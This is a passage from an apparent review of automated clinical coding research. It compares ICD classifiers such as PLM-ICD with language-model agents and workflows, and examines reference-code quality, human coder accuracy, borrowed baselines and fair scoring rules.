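$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2{,}370}{2 \times 2{,}370 + 2{,}880 + 1{,}044} = 0.55$$

A classifier that reproduced the hospital's codes perfectly would therefore score a micro-F1 of only 0.55 on MDACE, or 0.61 without the unconfirmed procedures. PLM-ICD scored not far below that in the two MDACE tests described earlier (0.48 and 0.53), although those tests used somewhat different sets of codes.

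Changed guidelines are one likely reason for the low overlap, so it doesn't mean that the hospital got half its codes wrong. Cheng and colleagues can't verify this explanation without knowing how the hospital worked.

### What MDACE's agreement figure measures

MDACE's reputation for quality rests partly on a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 between its inpatient coders, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

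At the start of the project, two coders independently coded the same three charts, and alpha was 0.53. They then reviewed each other's work, discussed the differences and left any remaining disputes to their supervisor. After this review, alpha for the same three charts was 0.97. For the professional-fee charts, the same process raised alpha from 0.24 to 0.96.

The high figure shows that the coders could settle almost all their differences through discussion, not that they would independently choose the same codes for the other 299 charts. But 0.53 probably understates how well they agreed on codes, because alpha here also measures agreement on the evidence they marked. Two coders who found the same diagnosis in different parts of a chart counted as disagreeing.

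The coders coded each chart from scratch, but could then look at the hospital's codes and search the chart again for anything they had missed. This probably caught some oversights. Without this second search, the overlap with the hospital's codes might have been lower than 45%.

For RD-IV-10, a dataset from *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, annotators received the MIMIC-IV summaries together with the hospital's codes and marked the evidence for those codes. Most of its notes have almost exactly the same codes as MIMIC-IV, so the dataset can't serve as an independent check on the codes, though it is useful for testing explanations.

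### When both coders are right

Some disagreements remain even after experts remove the errors. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, compared the codes that two separate teams produced for the same 110 ACI-BENCH notes. The average Jaccard score between the two sets of codes was 73%. Two clinical coders then reviewed every code and found that 90% of one team's codes and 86% of the other's were defensible. Removing the indefensible codes raised the Jaccard score only to 77%.

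The two teams had no codes in common for one constipated patient, yet the auditor accepted all four of their codes. One team chose K59.09 (other constipation) and added a code for missing COVID-19 vaccination. The other chose K59.00 (unspecified constipation) and added a code for quadriplegia.

Shing and colleagues call these differences coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's policy on what to record and how much documentation to require. In one of the two teams, two coders coded each note and resolved their disagreements, which helps catch mistakes but doesn't remove the style they share. A Jaccard score of 73% corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, so even a competent second team would score well below 1 on these short notes.

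### Who gains from the hospital's omissions

A classifier learns a hospital's coding habits from its training notes, including which conditions the hospital tends to leave out. An agent that follows the official guidelines gets a false positive whenever it codes a condition the hospital left out.

Suppose that 100 test patients have a history of smoking that should be coded under the guidelines. The hospital coded it for only 40 of them, almost all with heart or lung disease. The agent codes it for all 100. The classifier has learned the hospital's pattern and codes it for 40 patients, 36 of whom have the code in the reference.

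| System | Reference | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Hospital's codes | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Classifier | Hospital's codes | 36 | 4 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Agent | Corrected codes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Classifier | Corrected codes | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.57 |

Correcting the reference reverses the ranking without any change to either system.

The classifier's advantage depends on the omissions being predictable. If the hospital had recorded smoking for a random 40 of the 100 patients, a calibrated classifier would score each patient at about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.29, it would code all 100 and get the same F1 of 0.57 as the agent. If the hospital had recorded smoking for only ten, the scores would fall below the threshold, so the classifier would never output the code and would have ten false negatives. The agent would have 90 false positives.

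The advantage also depends on how many codes are missing. If the hospital missed 14% of hypertension cases, an agent that codes every case correctly would still have an F1 of 0.92 on that code. For the code missed most often among the ten frequent codes, at 35%, its F1 would be about 0.85. The omissions Searle and colleagues found are therefore too few to explain F1 scores near 0.5 by themselves.

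Direct evidence that classifiers benefit from local habits is suggestive but weak. Motzfeldt and colleagues attribute PLM-ICD's lead on frequent codes mainly to training on data from the same intensive care unit as the test notes, but they didn't test this separately. For *Read, Attend, and Code*, Kim and Ganapathi (2021) hired two professional coders to recode 508 MIMIC-III summaries and compared the results with the hospital's codes. The paper's classifier had a micro-Jaccard score of 42%, compared with about 11% for the coders.

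The human score probably underestimates coders' usual accuracy. The coders had to pick from a list of 4,075 codes on a basic web page, and they saw only the discharge summary. They finished in about 30 hours, so they spent at most about seven minutes per note, while Kim and Ganapathi give a rate equal to 24 minutes per chart as typical for inpatient coding. The classifier was better than the coders at predicting the codes this hospital had recorded, but that doesn't make it a better coder, and Kim and Ganapathi don't claim superhuman accuracy.

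Shing and colleagues tested whether a language model does better when its prompt describes the local coding style. They scored about 150 coded notes from each dataset on up to ten features of that style, such as how many secondary conditions the coders include, and used the scores to write a description for the prompt given to Claude Opus 4.8. On one set of ACI-BENCH codes, the average F1 per note rose from 0.48 to 0.70. Part of this gain may come from clearer instructions, since a carefully written prompt without the style description reached 0.61.

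On MIMIC-IV, the description lowered F1 slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46. Shing and colleagues developed their ten points on outpatient notes with about two codes each, and they suspect the points are too coarse for inpatient notes with about 15. So it is still uncertain how much language models lose on MIMIC because they don't know the hospital's coding habits.

Poor reference codes probably hurt the classifier too, because it trains on them. If the same diagnosis is coded in some records but not others, the classifier learns to give that code a lower score. If nothing in the summary supports a code, the classifier may link it to unrelated words. The effect is largest for rare codes, since one mistake among ten examples is a tenth of the training data for that code. A language model that hasn't trained on MIMIC doesn't learn from these errors.

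Predictable omissions in a hospital's reference codes can raise a classifier's score on that hospital's own test notes, while random errors in the codes can make the same classifier worse everywhere.

### How accurate human coders are

Gan and colleagues' review of coding workflows compares PLM-ICD with human coders on two measures. One is exact match, the share of cases in which every code is right. Human coders scored 54% in a UK study of 50 episodes of care, and a monthly average of 67.5% over four months at a UK hospital. None of the six classifiers in the 2023 benchmark exceeded 1.1% on MIMIC.

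For individual codes, Gan and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Burns and colleagues, which found a median accuracy of 83.2% across 32 UK studies. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score is 44.0% on MIMIC-III, 46.8% on MIMIC-IV with ICD-9 and 42.1% on MIMIC-IV with ICD-10. Gan and colleagues conclude that PLM-ICD is at best half as good as an average human, though their own figures are slightly more favourable, since the model reaches 55.2% when only the first three characters of a code have to match.

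The comparison is rough because "accuracy" means different things in these studies. Most studies in the 2012 review judged a code by its first four characters, and some by only the first three. Other studies count only the principal diagnosis. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* reports that coders at a Malaysian teaching hospital got 76.4% of principal diagnoses right, and notes that studies of all diagnoses and procedures tend to find more errors.

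Accuracy on the main condition can also hide omissions. *Automated Clinical Coding* (2022) reports that Scottish coders got 88.8% of main conditions right to four characters in 2019–2020 but missed around 20% of common conditions. Those omissions would lower a Jaccard score.

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK coders, 50 episodes | Exact match | 54% |
| UK coders, 32 studies | Accuracy per code, definitions vary | Median 83.2%, range 50–98% |
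| Scottish coders | Main condition, four characters | 88.8% |
| Malaysian coders | Principal diagnosis | 76.4% |
| Two teams on ACI-BENCH | Jaccard, averaged over notes | 73% |
| Hospital's coders and MDACE coders | Jaccard, pooled over charts | 38% |
| PLM-ICD on MIMIC | Jaccard, full codes | 42–47% |
| Six classifiers on MIMIC | Exact match | At most 1.1% |

The 38% for MDACE comes from the counts above, with 2,370 shared codes out of 6,294 in either set. It is lower than PLM-ICD's score on MIMIC, although professional coders assigned both sets. Missing operative notes and changed guidelines partly explain the low figure, but it still shows how misleading it can be to compare 83.2% from UK hospitals with 44% from MIMIC.

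Exact match also gets much harder as the number of codes per case grows. A coder who got each code right 83.2% of the time, independently, would get all 15 codes of a typical MIMIC note right only about 6% of the time. At the same accuracy, an exact match rate of 54% would be expected for cases with three or four codes. Differences in the number of codes per case could therefore explain most of the gap between 54% and 1.1%.

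Human coders and classifiers are also scored against different reference standards. Searle and colleagues note that the studies in the 2012 review varied in how they chose cases, which records they checked and whether the checkers were qualified coders. PLM-ICD receives only the summary and is scored against unchecked codes assigned by people who had the full chart.

*Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023) made a fairer comparison by scoring people and software against the same agreed codes for diagnoses in UK outpatient letters. Human coders matched the agreed code exactly 78% of the time and the software 62%. Allowing codes one step away raised the figures to 86% and 76%. The gap is much smaller than the one between UK coders and PLM-ICD, but the task was easier because doctors had already written out the diagnoses to be coded.

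## Direct comparisons of classifiers and language-model systems

To compare classifiers with language-model systems properly, a study must have both code the same notes. Only a few studies have done this, and companies with an interest in coding software took part in several of them.

### Code Like Humans on MDACE

Motzfeldt and colleagues compared their workflow, Code Like Humans, with PLM-ICD on the MDACE test split. They trained PLM-ICD on the ICD-10 notes in MIMIC-IV. The workflow was not trained on coded notes, and they ran it with five language models. Corti, a company that sells coding software, employs four of the six authors and helped fund the study.

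| System | Language model | Candidate codes | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | – | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| PLM-ICD | – | 6,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Single prompt | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Code Like Humans | Qwen3, 8 billion | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Code Like Humans | o3-mini | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Code Like Humans | Llama, 70 billion | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
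| Code Like Humans | o4-mini | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Code Like Humans | Qwen3, 235 billion | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Code Like Humans | Llama, 70 billion | 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The best-controlled comparison uses the same Llama model and the same 1,000 candidate codes for both methods. A single prompt scores 0.28, and the four-step workflow scores 0.38.

The largest workflow scores five points lower than PLM-ICD on micro-F1 and three points higher on macro-F1. The paper concludes that the workflow is better on rare codes and the classifier on frequent ones. The evidence for the claim about rare codes is weak. It consists of the macro-F1 scores, with no separate score for rare codes, and a three-point lead on a test set as small as MDACE could easily be chance. The workflow also leads only when it chooses from the short list of candidates. When the mid-sized workflow had to choose from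 all 70,000 codes, its macro-F1 was 0.14, well below the 0.21 that PLM-ICD scored when choosing from 6,000.

Motzfeldt and colleagues also write that the workflow performs comparably to PLM-ICD while handling a label set 70 times larger, but this claim combines two different tests. The model that came close to PLM-ICD was tested with 1,000 candidate codes, while a smaller model tested with 70,000 trailed by 14 points. If the largest workflow lost as much from the longer list as the mid-sized one did, its micro-F1 would be about 0.37 and its macro-F1 about 0.18.

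The comparison is unfair to both systems. PLM-ICD trained on notes from the same hospital as the test notes, which probably helped it. But those training notes were discharge summaries, and MDACE also contains many other kinds of document. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 was 0.55 on discharge summaries, 0.41 on doctors' notes and only 0.15 on radiology reports. The paper doesn't break down the workflow's score by document type, so the gap on discharge summaries alone could be wider or narrower than five points.

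### What a shorter list of candidates does

All systems in that study did better with fewer candidate codes. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 fell two points when its list grew from 1,000 to 6,000 codes, and the mid-sized workflow's fell six points when its list grew from 1,000 to 70,000.

A short list of codes removes wrong answers that a system might otherwise give. ICD-10-CM has many diabetes codes, which differ by type of diabetes and complications. If only two of them occur in the benchmark, a system can't wrongly choose any of the others. Corti's *Symphony for Medical Coding*, a company report on the successor to Code Like Humans, makes this argument against restricted lists, though it uses them too. The 1,000 codes for MDACE are the ones that occur in the dataset, so the list also reveals which of the many thousands of rare codes are worth considering, information a hospital doesn't have for future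 patients.

Motzfeldt and colleagues measured the effect of list length more directly. For each note, they built lists that contained every correct code plus a growing number of wrong codes with similar descriptions, then ran only the last two steps of the workflow. With no wrong codes on the list, the third step was almost perfect, as one would expect. F1 fell for both steps as the list grew, but more slowly if the model also received the code descriptions and the guidelines, or if it could reason before answering.

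In real use, the correct codes aren't always on the list, and that creates the opposite pressure. *KREL* presents a workflow that searches all of ICD-10-CM, and it reports how many codes survive each stage on MDACE:

| Stage | Codes per note | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 467 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| After a second model ranks and trims the list | 49 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| After the language model's final check | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

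Of every 100 reference codes, 38 were missing from the candidate list when the language model made its final selection, and that selection removed only nine more. A longer list would include some of the 38, but the model would then have to reject even more wrong codes. A fixed-label classifier doesn't face this trade-off in the same form. It scores every code in its label set, so the only reference codes it loses before the final selection are those outside that set.

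Comparisons across label sets can also mislead when the tests differ in other ways. KREL scores 0.49 on MDACE with the benchmark's own codes and 0.51 with all 70,000, but only the first test includes procedure codes, so the higher score doesn't mean that a longer list makes the task easier. Zhang and colleagues tested systems with both lists and, as expected, found lower scores with the complete one.

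### Common and rare codes on MIMIC-IV

Yock and colleagues designed their test to show how each kind of system does on rare codes, which macro-F1 measures poorly. They grouped the notes in a MIMIC-IV test set by whether the rarest code on each note was rare (at most 100 training examples), uncommon (101 to 1,000) or common (more than 1,000), and drew 50 notes from each group. They trained PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV and ran Code Like Humans under the name CodeSeeker. Four of the five authors list an affiliation with the computer company ASUS, which helped fund the research.

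A note with a rare code also has common ones, so the researchers couldn't simply compute F1 for each group of notes. They sorted the individual codes instead. For each frequency band $b$,

$$F_1^{b} = \frac{2\,TP_b}{2\,TP_b + FP_b + FN_b}$$

When F1 is computed by frequency band, correct and missed codes count in the band of the reference code, and wrong codes count in the band of the code that the system output. Mistaking one code for another can therefore lower the score in two bands. Suppose a patient has reference codes for hypertension (I10, common) and anthrax sepsis (A22.7, rare), and a system outputs I10 and A41.9, the common code for unspecified sepsis. The common band gets one true positive and one false positive, for an F1 of 0.67, and the rare band gets one false negative, for an F1 of 0.

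This method doesn't favor language models. If an agent outputs a code that never occurs in the training notes, the error counts as a false positive in the rare band, whereas PLM-ICD can't output such a code.

The table gives micro-F1 in each band. The agent is the one with nine tools described earlier, without PLM-ICD's suggestions.

| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | **0.656** |
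| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.560** | **0.483** | 0.607 |
| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| Agent, Mistral Large 3 | 0.209 | 0.275 | 0.485 |

On rare codes, CodeSeeker with Claude scores more than twice as high as PLM-ICD. The 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.61 for CodeSeeker and 0.17 to 0.28 for PLM-ICD, so chance doesn't explain the difference. PLM-ICD leads by five points on common codes, and the two score about the same on codes of intermediate frequency. These results are much better evidence for an advantage on rare codes than the macro-F1 scores from MDACE, because CodeSeeker could choose from the whole code list.

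PLM-ICD may score somewhat lower on rare codes than it could because the researchers tuned its single threshold for overall micro-F1. A lower threshold for rare codes might raise its score from 0.227, though probably not to 0.56.

The paper gives no total score, but its counts allow an estimate. The 150 notes have 233 rare, 660 uncommon and 1,403 common reference codes. If each system outputs about as many codes in a band as the reference contains, the overall micro-F1 is the average of the band scores weighted by these counts. For PLM-ICD, that is

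$$\frac{233 \times 0.227 + 660 \times 0.471 + 1{,}403 \times 0.656}{2{,}296} \approx 0.56$$

The same calculation gives 0.57 for CodeSeeker with Claude and 0.51 for the agent with Claude. The agent's published precision and recall allow an exact calculation, which also gives 0.51. On micro-F1 alone, PLM-ICD and CodeSeeker would have looked equal. Rare codes are overrepresented in this sample, however. On an ordinary sample, common codes would carry more weight and PLM-ICD would probably score higher.

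The choice of language model matters about as much as the choice between a classifier and a workflow. When GPT-5.2 replaces Claude, CodeSeeker's score on rare codes drops from 0.560 to 0.341, and its score on common codes falls 22 points below PLM-ICD's. The more flexible agent does not consistently beat the fixed workflow. It loses in every frequency band with Claude but wins on uncommon and common codes with GPT-5.2.

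Much of the agents' performance on rare codes comes from look-up tools. The agent with Claude scored 0.354 on rare codes with tools, but without them it scored 0.182, below PLM-ICD. The gain on common codes was smaller, from 0.498 to 0.577, and one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did slightly better without tools. Models seem to have learned the codes that appeared often in training and to need a reference for the rest.

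The tools use the 2020 edition of the code list, which fits notes written up to 2019, so the agent had no newer codes to confuse with the reference codes. The agent is slow, averaging 64 tool calls and 204 seconds per note with Claude.

### Injuries and external causes

CodeSeeker no longer leads on a second set of notes from the same study. Yock and colleagues collected 153 notes with codes for injuries, poisoning or their external causes, and scored only those codes, 480 in all. These cases usually need several codes that belong together. If a patient develops sepsis after surgery, for example, the coder may need one code for the infection, another for the operation that led to it, and a third for the place where it happened.

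| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.256 | **0.375** | **0.435** |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.276** | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

CodeSeeker finds almost none of these codes. The researchers say its fixed search can't reach the codes for external causes and places, which have their own index. That explains part of the failure, but not obviously the missed injury codes, which are in the main index. Another possible cause is the seventh character, which 142 of the 153 notes require. The index usually gives the code without it, so a workflow that failed to add it would get every such code wrong. The paper doesn't test this. If the missing character is the cause, a small repair to the software could raise the score a lot, and the near-zero results would be weak evidence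 about workflows in general.

According to the paper's text, the agent has the best results on rare and uncommon codes of this kind, but in the paper's table PLM-ICD is slightly ahead on the uncommon ones, 0.375 to 0.363. The intervals overlap almost completely for both rare and uncommon codes, so neither system has a reliable lead there. PLM-ICD is clearly better on common codes.

A classifier follows no rules and looks nothing up, but it can learn from past records that certain complications nearly always come with certain companion codes. The guidelines also often require a code for the place of an event, even if the note barely mentions a place. An agent finds such codes only if it searches for them. Between 66% and 86% of the codes that the agents missed, depending on the type, had never appeared in any of their searches. Once an agent found the right code, it seldom got the seventh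 character wrong.

These 480 codes come from only two chapters of ICD-10-CM, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for other rule-heavy areas, such as pregnancy or cancer.

### A language model trained on the same notes

In both of these studies, PLM-ICD had been trained on tens of thousands of coded notes, while the language models had not been trained on any. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* removes this difference. Researchers at Northwestern University trained two small language models (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B) and six classifiers on the same MIMIC notes with the same splits. They tuned one decision threshold per classifier on the validation notes.

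The language models were trained in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write out the reference codes for each training note. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers for each note, and a program computed the F1 of each answer. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely. A variant of the second stage added hints to some training prompts, listing correct codes that the model had missed before. At test time, every model received only the note and the instruction.

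The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. "Large" is the filtered label set of Edin and colleagues. (The paper calls it "full".)

| Model | MIMIC-III top 50, micro | MIMIC-III large, micro | MIMIC-III large, macro | MIMIC-IV top 50, micro | MIMIC-IV large, micro | MIMIC-IV large, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.681 | **0.597** | **0.283** | 0.735 | **0.596** | **0.237** |
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.117 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
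| After fine-tuning | 0.726 | 0.458 | 0.174 | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| After reinforcement learning | **0.736** | 0.565 | 0.194 | **0.736** | 0.586 | 0.206 |
| With hints in training | 0.735 | 0.566 | 0.200 | 0.734 | 0.587 | 0.212 |

With prompting alone, models of this size performed very poorly, with a micro-F1 below 0.06 on both large label sets. This was partly because the untrained models often wrote invalid codes or put them in the wrong place. The prompts also didn't list the permitted codes, so in the top-50 tests the models weren't given the 50 codes that counted. These results don't show what a large model can do with a good prompt and a code book.

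After training, the language model scores higher than PLM-ICD on the top 50 codes but lower on the large label sets. On MIMIC-III, it scores lower only because its recall is 0.514, compared with 0.584 for PLM-ICD; its precision is slightly higher. The lower recall fits its design, since it has to produce each code from memory instead of scoring them all. On MIMIC-IV, which has more training notes, it is only one point behind in micro-F1 but over three points behind in macro-F1.

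The classifiers seem unusually weak in the MIMIC-III top-50 test, where the language model has its clearest apparent win, 0.736 to 0.681. MultiResCNN scores 0.639 and CAML 0.545, whereas Kim and colleagues got 0.720 and 0.690 from the same designs on their corrected top-50 data. The Northwestern researchers reused settings from the 2023 benchmark for all the classifiers and don't report retuning for 50 codes. On MIMIC-IV top-50, where the same classifiers do much better, the language model leads PLM-ICD by 0.001.

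Motzfeldt and colleagues quote a score of 0.71 for PLM-ICD on "MIMIC-III-50", copied from the 2023 benchmark. MIMIC-III-50 is the older top-50 dataset from the CAML paper, with about 8,000 training notes. The Northwestern team took the 50 most frequent codes from a different split and dropped only the notes that had none of them, so their version should have several times as many training notes. More data should help PLM-ICD, but it scores three points lower on the Northwestern version. Comparing the language model's 0.736 with 0.71 would cut its lead by more than half, but that comparison would be no more valid than any other across different test notes.

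An experiment on the older dataset helps explain PLM-ICD's strength. Motzfeldt and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters to write out codes, and it reached a micro-F1 of only 0.40. When they replaced the part that generates text with label-wise attention, which scores each of the 50 codes, micro-F1 rose to 0.71, equal to PLM-ICD's. So the way a model outputs its codes can matter more than the underlying language model. Another small generative model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did reach 0.694 after fine-tuning in the Northwestern study, probably in part because it had more training notes than Llama's 7,500.

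All models in the Northwestern study received notes with their punctuation intact, whereas the 2023 benchmark had removed it. PLM-ICD scored 0.597 on MIMIC-III and 0.596 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.596 and 0.585 in that benchmark. Keeping the punctuation evidently did not lower the classifier's scores, so a comparison can give classifiers and language-model systems the same text.

Training the language model took far more computing power than training the classifiers, which each ran on one graphics card. Reinforcement learning on the large label set took about 160 hours on four faster cards, after 24 hours of fine-tuning. The researchers lacked the computing power to go beyond four billion parameters, so the study can't show whether a larger model trained the same way would outperform PLM-ICD.

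### Language models as a filter for PLM-ICD

A hospital could also combine the two kinds of system. In *Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding* (2025), PLM-ICD suggests 15 codes for each note and a language model accepts or rejects them. The paper tests this setup with four language models (three small ones and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 19,801 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries.

PLM-ICD's 15 suggestions had a precision of 55.8%, while the small language models had between 1.5% and 34.6% on their own. When used to filter PLM-ICD's suggestions, the small models kept two to eight codes per note. The abstract highlights Llama-3.2-3B, whose precision was 1.5% on its own and 55.1% as a filter, where it removed 73% of the false positives. The abstract describes the filter as the best trade-off.

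The study reports no recall or F1, on the grounds that human coders would add whatever is missing. But the published figures are enough to work out roughly what happened to the correct codes, if the 73% refers to PLM-ICD's list. Of 15 suggestions, about 8.4 were right and 6.6 wrong. Removing 73% of the wrong ones leaves 1.8. At a precision of 55.1%, only 2.2 right ones can remain beside them:

$$\frac{2.2}{2.2 + 1.8} \approx 0.55$$

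The filter therefore removed about 74% of the correct codes along with 73% of the wrong ones. Deleting suggestions at random would have done about as well. At the MIMIC-IV average of 15.7 reference codes per note, F1 would fall from about 0.55 to 0.22.

PLM-ICD can also shorten its own list by keeping only the highest-scoring codes. In the 2023 benchmark, its precision was 0.550 for the top 15 codes and 0.699 for the top eight. This is much better than Llama's result, and PLM-ICD keeps more codes without a language model to filter them. Filtering with a language model is a sensible idea, and a stronger model might do it well. But the Llama study doesn't show that it works with the small model it proposes, and reporting precision without recall hides this failure.

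Yock and colleagues tried a looser combination, in which an agent could ask PLM-ICD for suggestions and then search further. GPT-5.2 searched too little on its own and did better on rare codes with the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on rare codes with the suggestions, because it checked the classifier's candidates instead of looking for codes the classifier could not predict. The suggestions helped neither model with injuries and external causes.

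### Where recent agent papers get their baselines

Many papers on new agents and workflows include PLM-ICD in their results tables, but its scores don't necessarily come from a new run of the model. The next table shows what four recent papers tested and where their classifier scores come from. F1 is micro-F1 unless otherwise noted.

| Paper | Language model | Test set | Label set | F1 | PLM-ICD | Origin of PLM-ICD's score |
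|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedDCR* | GPT-5 | MDACE | About 1,000 codes | 0.51 | 0.48 | Unclear |
| *MedDCR* | GPT-5 | ACI-BENCH | About 1,000 codes | 0.52 | 0.42 | Unclear |
| *KREL* | GPT-4o | MDACE | Benchmark's codes | 0.49 | 0.48 | Copied from MedDCR |
| *KREL* | GPT-4o | ACI-BENCH | Benchmark's codes | 0.70 | 0.42 | Copied from MedDCR |
| *KREL* | GPT-4o | MDACE, diagnoses only | All of ICD-10-CM | 0.51 | – | No classifier |
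| *KREL* | GPT-4o | 500 MIMIC-IV notes | All of ICD-10-CM | 0.39 | – | No classifier |
| *LearnActCoder* | GPT-5 | 1,000 MIMIC-III notes | Unrestricted | 0.44 | 0.60 | Copied, different test notes |
| *LearnActCoder* | GPT-5 | 500 MIMIC-IV notes | Unrestricted | 0.41, averaged over notes | – | No classifier |
| Corti | Not named | MDACE | Benchmark's codes | 0.58 | 0.48 | Copied |

MedDCR, a paper from Oracle's health division, describes classifiers as methods that need retraining on coded data, but it doesn't make clear whether PLM-ICD was retrained or on which notes. This matters for ACI-BENCH, where MedDCR lists PLM-ICD at 0.42 and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.25. Because these baseline scores differ by 17 points on the same dataset, they can't support a claim of a ten-point lead.

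MedDCR's lead on MDACE also depends on the newer language model. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.47, which is 0.01 below PLM-ICD. The competing agents and workflows in MedDCR's table all ran on GPT-4o, so only the 0.47 is comparable with their scores. It is still the highest in that group, ahead of an automatic design method at 0.43 and Code Like Humans at 0.42.

Copying baseline scores from another paper can introduce new errors. *KREL*, which has one author from a medical technology company in Beijing, takes its restricted-list baselines from the MedDCR paper. Under a single label, it reports MedDCR's GPT-4o score on MDACE (0.47) and its GPT-5 score on ACI-BENCH (0.52). The GPT-4o score is a reasonable baseline because KREL also runs on GPT-4o. But KREL's claim to the best F1 on MDACE, at 0.49, holds only because its table omits MedDCR's score of 0.51.

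Corti has tested Symphony more widely than the others, on five datasets with five runs each. Symphony's 0.58 on MDACE is the highest score in the table, but its input was different. Corti joined all the notes from a hospital stay into one document, after finding that codes were often missing when a system coded notes individually, as in earlier work. The copied PLM-ICD score was measured without joining the notes. PLM-ICD reached 0.53 on MDACE diagnoses in the RAG-Coding study, so some of Symphony's ten-point lead over the copied score may come from the set-up.

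On ACI-BENCH, Symphony scored 0.74, ahead of copied scores of 0.58 for a fine-tuned Claude model and 0.52 for MedDCR. In its tests with complete code lists, Corti compares Symphony only with general-purpose language models. Symphony beat GPT-5.4 on procedure codes in MDACE, with an F1 of 37.3% to 30.0%, and on British neurology notes, with 32.9% to 18.1%. Two of the private datasets hold 563,153 emergency notes and 2,250,380 outpatient notes from a US healthcare provider. Corti doesn't report results for a classifier trained on collections of that size, which would be a strong baseline and the one that such a provider could most easily build for itself.

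*LearnActCoder*, from the health services company Optum, is the most careful of these papers about its baselines. It lists published classifier scores but states that they aren't a head-to-head ranking. It also tests its own parts on identical notes. On 250 MIMIC-IV notes, a single call to GPT-5 had an average F1 of 41.1%. Adding a second agent to review the codes, with up to three rounds of revision, gave 39.8%, and adding a memory of past mistakes gave 40.8%. None of these differences is statistically significant. The review raised recall and lowered precision, and the memory partly reversed both changes. Comparing only the full system with an old classifier score would not have shown that the extra agents didn't improve F1.

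*ICDAGENT* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of trained language models, one that proposes codes with reasons and one that checks the reasons. The abstract reports effective coding across several datasets and code standards but gives no scores. Zhang and colleagues include the eight-billion-parameter system among their baselines, alongside PLM-ICD and three workflows that they ran on GPT-5. Running all the workflows on one language model is better practice than mixing GPT-4o and GPT-5 in one table.

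Newer models have replaced nearly all the language models in these comparisons. GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and the small Llama and Qwen models are well out of date, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also have successors. None of these studies compares GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models with a classifier trained for the task. These models could well do better than the older ones, but that isn't certain, since several newer models rank below older ones on MedCode.

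## Requirements for a fair comparison

Most of the comparisons so far vary something besides the system. Even when two systems code the same note, changing only the scoring rule can change which one ranks higher.

Suppose a hospital's coders assigned twelve codes to a note, and the benchmark's frequency filter removed two rare ones. An agent and a classifier each find eight of the ten remaining codes and add two wrong codes from the label set. The agent also finds both removed codes, which the classifier can't output.

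| Scoring rule | System | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered reference, all predictions count | Agent | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.73 |
| | Classifier | 8 | 2 | 2 | **0.80** |
| Full reference | Agent | 10 | 2 | 2 | **0.83** |
| | Classifier | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Filtered reference, predictions outside the label set discarded | Agent | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| | Classifier | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |

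The agent loses on the filtered reference because its two correct rare codes count as false positives. On the full reference, those codes count as correct, and the classifier is penalized for missing them. Removing them from both the reference and the agent's output produces a tie, since the systems differed only on those two codes.

### Keep the unfiltered reference codes

The agent gets credit for every code it got right only when it is scored against the full reference. Discarding predictions outside the label set also hides mistakes. If the agent had listed four more codes from outside the label set, all wrong, its F1 with discarding would still be 0.80. Against the full reference, it would have ten true positives, six false positives and two false negatives, for an F1 of 0.71, just below the classifier's 0.73.

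A ten-example filter removes only about one code for every three notes in MIMIC-IV, so the worked note is unusual. The top-50 label set has a much larger effect because it keeps only about 32% of code occurrences. If codes outside the top 50 counted as false positives, an agent that coded every MIMIC-IV note perfectly would have a precision of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.48.

A fair comparison needs a rule for scoring predicted codes that don't exist in any edition. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* excludes malformed and invalid codes before scoring, so they don't count as false positives. This is reasonable if the finished product would remove them anyway. A simple policy is to score what the system would send to the hospital's billing software. Developers who want invalid codes removed can build the check into the system.

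Keeping all the reference codes has only minor drawbacks. Researchers have to go back to the original database for the codes that the filter dropped. Macro-F1 also becomes noisier, so they should pool the rare codes and report them as a group.

### Report a restricted and an open label set

Motzfeldt and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to compare systems on both a restricted list of codes and the full list. The restricted list shows how well each system chooses among codes that both can output, while the full list is closer to real use, where any valid code may be correct.

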